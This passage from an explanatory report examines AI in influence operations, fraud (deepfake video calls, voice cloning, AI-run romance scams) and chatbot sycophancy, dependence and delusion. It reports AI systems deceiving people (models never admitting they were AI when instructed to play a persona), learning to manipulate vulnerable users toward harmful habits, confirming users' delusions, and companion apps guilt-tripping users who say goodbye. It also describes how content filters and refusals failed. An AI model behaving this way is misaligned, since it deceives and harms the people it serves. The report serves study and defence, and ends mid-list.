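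An operation that posts under many fake personas could persuade people even if no single message is very convincing, because people treat the opinions of others as evidence. Suppose 20 residents discuss a planned wind farm in a local forum, with 12 against it and eight in favour. An operator adds ten personas who support it, so apparent support rises from 40% to 60%. Hundreds of silent readers may conclude that their neighbours support the plan, and some opponents may stop posting because they think they are alone. A reader who knew that one person had written ten of the comments would count them as one opinion.

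Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics, show different communities different versions of events, and fill the web with text that later AI models learn from. The last tactic resembles what the Pravda network is suspected of trying to do.

The evidence for parts of this mechanism is fairly good. The Zurich experiment showed that AI personas with invented lives can take part in a forum for months, though its accounts did not support one another. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They replied to and reposted each other, and promoted dubious websites, many of them about cryptocurrency. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando and colleagues, 2025) simulates an influence operation on a social network made up entirely of AI agents.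 Agents that knew only which others shared their goal coordinated almost as well as those that discussed and voted on a strategy.

AI can also make an existing operation more productive. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. None of this work shows a swarm changing what a real public thinks most people believe, so the full mechanism remains a forecast.

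There is reason to doubt this, because a swarm needs accounts that platforms do not remove and an audience that reads them. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Internet Research Agency's posts before the 2016 US election, and that exposure had no meaningful relation to changes in attitudes or voting. Schroeder and colleagues cite this finding but argue that AI removes the limits on labour that held such operations back. Their argument is plausible for the quality and number of posts but less convincing for reach, since the China-linked campaigns of 2026 had capable AI and stayed in Category 1.

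People may also rely less on online opinion once they suspect that many accounts are fake. A swarm's false majorities would then be less convincing, but so would real majorities, and people could dismiss their opponents as bots. This distrust would do damage even if the swarm never persuaded anyone.

A swarm is most likely to succeed in a small forum. Ten personas can reverse the apparent majority among 20 residents but would be too few to do so among the millions who discuss a presidential election. Local disputes also attract fewer journalists and researchers, so a successful swarm would be harder to notice. An experiment could test the effect of a swarm's comments by showing people the same discussion with and without them, and asking what they think and what they believe their neighbours think.

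### How investigators detect operations

An AI developer can look at how its customers behave, and operators often reveal themselves through their requests, for example by writing prompts in Persian that ask for English comments from invented Americans. The developer can then search for the resulting text online and find the accounts that posted it. OpenAI's August investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the Burke Institute's copied articles. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writers were Russian speakers, which made the posts harder for readers to recognise but gave OpenAI a clear warning.

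This method works only while operators stay with one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes actors who moved between several models, and one connection that investigators could make only because Anthropic had published its own findings. The Stop News operation used other companies' tools to make videos. Developers can share what they know, but they can't see how someone uses an open model on a private computer.

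Social media platforms see other evidence, such as which device an account uses, where it connects from and when it posts. One of the Iranian operation's journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer, but X publicly showed that his account connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram publicly listed his account as being in Iran. Anyone could have checked this before publishing his work. However, a VPN can hide a location, and many honest people use one.

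Accounts that share the same material may be connected. In its June 2026 investigation, OpenAI found that an account in the tariff campaign had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection, since anyone can repost an image.

The text itself is usually the weakest clue to an influence operation. Yang and Menczer found their botnet because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT refusals identifying it as an AI language model. Standard tools for detecting bots and AI-written text could not reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones. An operator can remove this clue by deleting such posts. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify influence operations, because many honest people use AI to improve their writing, and the Social Research Center's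 articles were mostly human work.

When covert accounts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to influence operations, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 covert accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will be covert. If the platform also requires a second, independent signal of the same accuracy, it will flag 810 covert accounts and about 100 honest ones, which raises the covert share to about 89%.

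Coordination, such as many accounts sharing the same links within minutes, often provides that second signal. A swarm that varies its wording and timing would weaken the signal. Its personas would still have to push the same opinions to the same audience. Investigators could look for that pattern, but genuine activists produce it too. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination and test their detectors against simulated swarms. They also propose ways for users to prove they are human, which would make fake accounts more expensive but could expose dissidents who need anonymity.

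Neither signal would have stopped the forged emails to schools or the articles sent to editors. The best check in those cases was to contact the supposed sender independently, for example by calling the education authority's published phone number. An editor could ask an unknown writer for a video call and references from people the editor already knows. PeaceVoice tightened its AI policy after the exposure, but a rule about how writers use AI does not establish who they are. The Social Research Center would be harder to catch even with a phone call, because a real researcher would have answered and told the truth as far as they knew it. An investigator would have had to ask who paid the researchers and find out whether anyone had ever met Mia Clark.

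## Fraud by cloned voices, fake video and automated messages

Criminals also hide who is speaking, but they may need to convince only one person who can make a payment. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like his colleagues.

### The Arup fraud, step by step

The employee worked in the finance department. The South China Morning Post reported that in mid-January he received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, in which a fraudster imitates a trusted sender to get money or information. But he dropped his doubts after joining a video conference whose participants looked and sounded like people he knew, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim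 to deepfake scam* (2024).

Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available video and audio, Business Insider reports. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters.

| Step | Check that could have stopped the fraud | Why it failed |
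|---|---|---|
| Message from the "chief financial officer" | The employee's own suspicion | He was suspicious but did not contact headquarters. |
| Request for secrecy | Advice from colleagues | Secrecy gave him a reason not to ask anyone. |
| Video call | Recognising faces and voices | The fakes resembled people he knew. |
| Fifteen transfers | Approval by the company and its banks | The payments went through. |

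The video call mattered most because it seemed to confirm the message, although the same fraudsters were behind both. *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, a CNN story reproduced by WebJosh, reports that Arup said its internal systems were not compromised. Software that looks for intruders would therefore have had nothing to find. Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether anyone else had to approve the payments.

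### What AI changes in fraud

Scammers posed as bosses and relatives long before AI, but they could rarely sound like a particular person. A voice-cloning system turns a short recording into a numerical description of the voice, then uses it to speak new text, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has therefore supplied the material for a clone.

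AI also removes the clumsy wording that used to give many fraudsters away. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia describe using ChatGPT to polish their messages and translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian.

Fraudsters can make a false story more believable by researching the target. One woman interviewed for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) had posted that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed veterinary clinic, which asked for more than $780 for surgery. Nothing in her account suggests that AI was involved, but software that reads posts and drafts a story for each one could let fraudsters do this to far more people.

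The largest change may be in frauds that take weeks of conversation. A human scammer can keep up only a limited number of these conversations at once, while an LLM can answer thousands of people and use each person's earlier messages in its replies.

### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

A listener on the phone may have to judge whether a voice belongs to a particular person and whether it is human at all. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these judgements separately, using a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 Americans.

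In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener heard the same speaker in 83% of pairs containing a real voice and its clone, 100% of pairs containing two real recordings of one person, and 11% of pairs containing real recordings of two similar-sounding people. Another 300 people heard one voice at a time and judged whether it was real. They recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as human, where guessing would give 50%.

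A much larger experiment from November 2026 found cloned voices less convincing. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures.

| Recording compared with a real one of the speaker | Share of answers "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another real recording of the speaker | 69% |
| Clone of the speaker | 59% |
| Real recording of a different speaker | 26% |
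| Clone of a different speaker | 27% |

In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone about 85% as often as they accepted a genuine recording of the same person, so the gap between 83% and 59% does not mean that clones have become worse. Tang and Groh's listeners also often failed to match two real recordings, probably because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice and the sound quality vary.

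These listeners mostly heard strangers, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials they could not correctly name the first speaker. A parent knows a child's voice very well. Familiarity makes people better at matching real voices, so it might also help them notice a clone. But a parent who hears crying on a poor phone line has a harder task than a volunteer comparing two clear recordings. Live Science reports that Sharon Brightwell, who lost $15,000 after a call in which her daughter seemed to be in tears after an accident, said, "There is nobody that could convince me that it wasn't her."

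A fraudster posing as a bank clerk does not need to imitate a particular person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by ordinary AI voices. The participants classified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh"s and "um"s into both versions.

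The human readers' low score is weak evidence that AI voices sound more human than people do, because the experiment used only two AI voices and two human readers, and one stiff reader could have lowered the score considerably. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 clones with the 40 people they imitated and found that the clones could sound as real as the human voices, but not more so.

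### A week of messages from a person and a machine

In romance-baiting, fraudsters contact many people, form online relationships with the promising ones over weeks or months to build trust, and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to do this work. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, mainly by following scripts in text chats. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

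All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. ChatGPT mostly helped workers write rather than replacing them, because the labour of trafficked people still cost less than automated chats. Operations would have less reason to keep using workers if model prices fell.

To test whether an AI could do the trust-building, the researchers had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. They told the participants that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed plans based on real scams but without any romance, and participants had to message each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

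Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% installed its app, while 18% installed the human partner's. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as attentive and a good listener, which suggests that it won trust partly by seeming more interested than the human partners.

About ten people installed the app the AI recommended and about four installed the one the human partners recommended, so the estimate of the difference is imprecise. The AI also recommended a productivity tool, which some participants may have found more useful than the human partners' puzzle game. The human partners had only six hours of training, while a real scammer may have months of practice. Installing a free app also doesn't show that someone would hand over their savings. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI can pass as a friend for a week than that it is more than twice as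 effective as a human scammer.

Some participants suspected the AI during the week but accepted its denials and excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. The result could also mean that people notice the signs but need a reason to take them seriously, in which case a warning before the conversation might help.

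Shorter scams can be automated too. Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an AI phone system got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Judging how much AI adds would also require the success rate of human callers using the same story. Crime reports cannot provide this comparison for phishing emails, because the recipient of a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

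### How much money is involved

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, counted AI-related complaints for the first time. The 22,364 AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints, and their losses of about $893 million made up 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. The average loss per AI-related complaint was almost $40,000, about twice the overall average.

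| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, account for just over $5 million. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a business contact to redirect a company's payment. The Arup loss, which is not in these figures, would have nearly doubled the AI-related total for business email compromise, so one large case can greatly change a year's total.

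The FBI's figure probably understates AI's role in fraud, because many victims never notice that AI was used. They can't tell from a fluent message or an attractive profile picture how the fraudster made it. Many victims also don't report the fraud to the FBI.

The FBI's figure could also overstate AI's part in some cases. The category covers complaints that report "AI-related information", which may include frauds that merely advertise an AI trading product. The FBI also counts the entire loss, even if AI supplied only a photograph. A victim who mistook a stranger's sobbing for a relative's may later assume the voice was cloned.

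Gallup asked a representative sample of 5,173 American adults about scams, including unreported ones. About 6% said they had lost money to one in 2025, which implies 15 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. That total covers all scams, not only those that used AI. When asked directly, 12% of respondents who described a scam in their household said it had involved AI or a deepfake.

If those scams were as costly as the others, AI would have been involved in about $8 billion of losses, nine times the FBI's figure. But the 12% comes from only 50 to 60 people and is a share of scams, not of money. Half of the victims lost $500 or less, while a few lost tens of thousands, so the total for AI depends heavily on whether it was used in the few expensive cases. Respondents also had to guess whether a fraudster had used AI, and being asked directly may have prompted some to say yes.

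Some of the gap between the FBI and Gallup figures comes from underreporting, since only 7% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to federal law enforcement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for this by scaling up the FBI's data, and estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the reported amount, almost the same multiple as for online crime as a whole. But Gallup found that people report large losses more often than small ones, and AI-related complaints involve unusually large losses. Multiplying by seven may therefore overcorrect for unreported fraud, but it does not account for victims who complained without realising that AI was involved.

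### Defences that try to recognise the fake

Researchers have tested several ways to help people or software recognise AI, mostly with poor results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, the listeners were hardly better at telling human from AI speech in new sentences. Their brain responses to the two kinds of speech had begun to differ, so longer training might achieve more, but fraudsters would also be using better clones by then.

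Labels that state where a recording came from may not help much. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) found that such labels had no significant overall effect in an experiment with 47 listeners, though a sample that small could miss a modest benefit. Fraudsters also would not label their fakes honestly.

Automatic detectors can find traces that people miss, but Barrington and colleagues point out that most analyse a recording after the call, when a victim needs the warning during it. Software that listened to every call would also raise privacy concerns. Tang and Groh expect a bank's voice identification system to accept many clones if its developers trained it only to match speakers, since a clone is designed to sound like the customer.

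Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use to screen messages, using 250 invented conversations for each kind of scam. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and the messages it flagged in those were harmless. Filters from OpenAI and Google correctly identified none of the romance scams. During the trust-building stage, the fraudster mostly asks about the victim's day and offers sympathy, so a filter that judges one message at a time has little to flag. The researchers suggest examining how a whole conversation develops, for example when rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments, but they did not test this.

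Refusals by the models were no more effective. The researchers gave 2024 and 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions for their human persona and asked each one 100 times whether it was an AI. None ever answered that it was. Newer models may behave differently, but it is harder for a model to refuse a request to be friendly than a request to promote a conspiracy theory, which GPT-5.2 mostly resisted. A gang can also switch to an open model. Developers may do better to look for customers who paste in chats with dozens of strangers, much as OpenAI found covert propagandists by how they used ChatGPT.

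### Defences that do not depend on the voice

Another approach is to assume that any voice or face could be fake and check the request in some other way. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from individual cases.

The simplest check is to end the call and phone the person back on a number already on file. A fraudster can control the incoming call but usually not the number in the company's directory, so the check works however good the clone is. At Arup, contact with headquarters exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. The employee was suspicious at first, but a video call reassured him, which suggests that companies should require a call-back for every large or unusual payment. The rule has to cover requests from senior managers too, because fraudsters are likely to imitate them.

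A call-back to confirm payment details protects only the payments it is used for. One accountant told Gallup that a colleague at her work phones to confirm the details before a wire transfer, but she lost money herself to a fraudulent advertisement on social media.

Families can agree on a code word to use in an emergency. A scammer can clone a daughter's voice but won't know a word she has shared only with her family. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, one participant's family chose a code word after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call. This one case does not show how often people remember to ask for the word when they think a relative is in danger.

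Caller authentication, in which phone companies verify that a call comes from the number on the screen, makes it harder to fake a bank's number. It does not verify who is speaking, and it would not have helped against the fake video conference used to defraud Arup or scams that begin with a friendship on WhatsApp.

Banks can also hold unusual payments for a time. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered nothing, so stopping a payment helps much more than trying to trace it later. If Arup's 15 transfers were equal, a hold and a phone call after the first would have limited the loss to about $1.7 million. A delay would help victims of romance-baiting less, because they have trusted the fraudster for weeks and may well confirm the payment when the bank asks.

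## Agreeable chatbots, emotional dependence and delusions

Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, so a chatbot can win the kind of trust that romance scammers work for without anyone planning it. One side effect of this training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories were instructed to do so, but a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief just by agreeing with it.

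### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

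The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

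The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' approval. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy because users may like sycophantic answers.

### How approval turns into agreement

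Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the problem through the usual stages of training on human preferences:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers with high scores.

A slight preference for agreement in the first stage becomes a higher score in the second, and the third can amplify it. In the most common version of the second stage, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on *d*, the difference between their scores:

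*chance* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by *d* = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the third stage, where all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

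*odds after* = *odds before* × *e*^(*βd*)

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. With *β* = 1 they rise to 0.375, so it agrees 27% of the time. With *β* = 5 it agrees 65% of the time. Training on the ratings of mildly biased raters can therefore turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually agrees with them. If the model had never agreed, its odds would have been zero and the training would have left them at zero.

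Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the others, so training on preferences does not always push towards agreement.

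Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Users give thumbs-up ratings to answers to their own questions, which may be why adding these ratings to the GPT-4o update was risky.

Some sycophancy arises before a model is trained on people's ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from before post-training to release. Even the models without any post-training gave way to a wrong claim in the question, and they did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. These models largely did not drop a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but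 this behaviour appeared in every post-trained model. Changing how people rate answers might therefore make models less likely to drop correct answers when challenged, but leave much of their tendency to accept wrong claims in the question.

Training on user feedback could also teach a model to target particular users, which is worse than general flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked a chatbot therapist about their harmful habits and rewarded it for encouraging those habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

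Standard tests for sycophancy often showed nothing unusual, because the model behaved badly with so few users. Filtering the training data helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The vulnerable users in the simulation were easy to spot, since their descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent. The simulation therefore shows that a model can target vulnerable users, but not how likely this is with real users.

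### What agreement does to people

The most direct evidence on the effects comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that on average the models did so 49% more often than people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of answers, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. The article's labels suggest that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it is a relative increase, their rate would be about 58%.

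The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human figure is zero because of this selection, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between a model and an individual person. Still, the models often contradicted a clear majority. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

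Three experiments then tested how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The table shows the difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, between the answers of participants who received agreement and those who received criticism.

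| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants still preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. When writing to the other person in the quarrel, half of the participants the chatbot had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those it had criticised. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the adviser was human changed how people judged the quarrel. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

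In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment nobody had judged who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel certain. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and a person may feel differently about apologising a week later.

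*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. In this experiment, British participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model received one of these positions or none, with no instruction to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead.

| Model's position | Change in opinion compared with the control group (11-point scale) | Conversations with sycophancy |
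|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 87.4% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 86.9% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 98.2% |

When the model was sycophantic, people enjoyed the conversation more and thought the model agreed with them more and was more persuasive. But sycophancy was not associated with how much they changed their opinions, so how persuasive people found the model was a poor guide to whether it had persuaded them.

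The two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. The voice study would count a conversation as sycophantic if the model flattered someone and softened every objection, even if it argued against their opinion. Only about 40 of its 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the comparison could have missed an effect of nearly half a point. The results are compatible if endorsement strengthens a judgement someone already holds, while a flattering manner mainly makes the conversation more pleasant.

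### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Experiments cannot show how often harmful agreement happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude models rated the transcripts and summarised groups of similar ones so that the researchers did not have to read users' conversations.

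The researchers asked whether a conversation could leave someone holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is scrubland. It could distort her judgement by pressing her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it could draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

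| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

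The figures in the last column are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chat to report that they regret its advice. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated ordinary events such as technical faults as proof, with replies like "CONFIRMED". In another, it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods. These conversations tended to escalate, as the user sought confirmation, received it and built a larger claim on it. When users delegated their actions to Claude, it often wrote complete messages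 to partners or relatives. Some users sent these messages and later said "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average only when people had acted or judged against their own values, and these people often expressed regret. A company that trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward distortions that users fail to notice.

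Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind used to train Claude and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. Such a model is better than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it would not correct the problem.

A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of potential distortion of beliefs every day. That comes to almost 28 million conversations a year, but the number of people would be only 76,000 if the same users had one such conversation every day, rather than the 28 million it would be if nobody had more than one. The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so the number of people cannot be estimated from its data.

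Because severe conversations are so rare, even a small error rate could also distort the estimate. If the rating model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement but does not rule out such errors. Other chatbots may also have different rates. The descriptions of what goes wrong are therefore more reliable than the exact frequency.

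### Companion apps and dependence

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters that act as friends, partners or mentors and remember earlier conversations. But many people use general assistants in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and far more of them had turned to general assistants than to companion apps.

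*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found AI companions can reduce loneliness and make people feel heard. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, conducted by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but these accounts deserve as much attention as individual reports of harm.

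The results of randomised trials are less dramatic than either kind of story. Kirk and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, had participants talk to a version of the open model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, ranging from cold to very warm.

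In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, users of warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of cold ones did, and their sadness grew faster. They also felt more understood by the model, though this feeling declined from week to week. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

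The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A rise of a few points is much milder than being unable to cope without a chatbot. The trial is stronger evidence that people's first impressions of a warm chatbot overstate how much they will go on enjoying it, which is a problem for any developer that trains on immediate ratings.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, the word games were more habit-forming in the month after the trial. Companions are therefore not addictive for everyone who tries one, but people who seek one out may respond differently from people assigned to use one.

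Some apps also try to keep their users talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye. The characters made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding them back. These tactics made people stay longer. Unlike accidental sycophancy, this manipulation would be easy for a company to find by reading its characters' farewells.

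The best evidence on long-term use comes from people who had chosen a companion chatbot themselves. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. The researchers attribute the lower well-being mainly to less time with other people.

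The link is small. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and a difference of one standard deviation in that time was associated with a difference of about 0.14 in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot show which came first. Someone who has lost touch with friends may turn to a chatbot as a result. Also, 63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, so those who had been harmed most or had lost interest may be missing.

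### Reported delusions and deaths

Chatbots could seriously harm a few people even if their average effects are small. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, and clinicians have since described such cases. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and sleeping very little, and either could have contributed.

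"AI psychosis" is the popular name for these cases, not a diagnosis. The Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues adds transcript evidence from a group of about 50 conversations in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude had supported. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. The study did not assess anyone's mental health, so it can't show whether these users had a psychiatric illness.

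Several families have gone to court:

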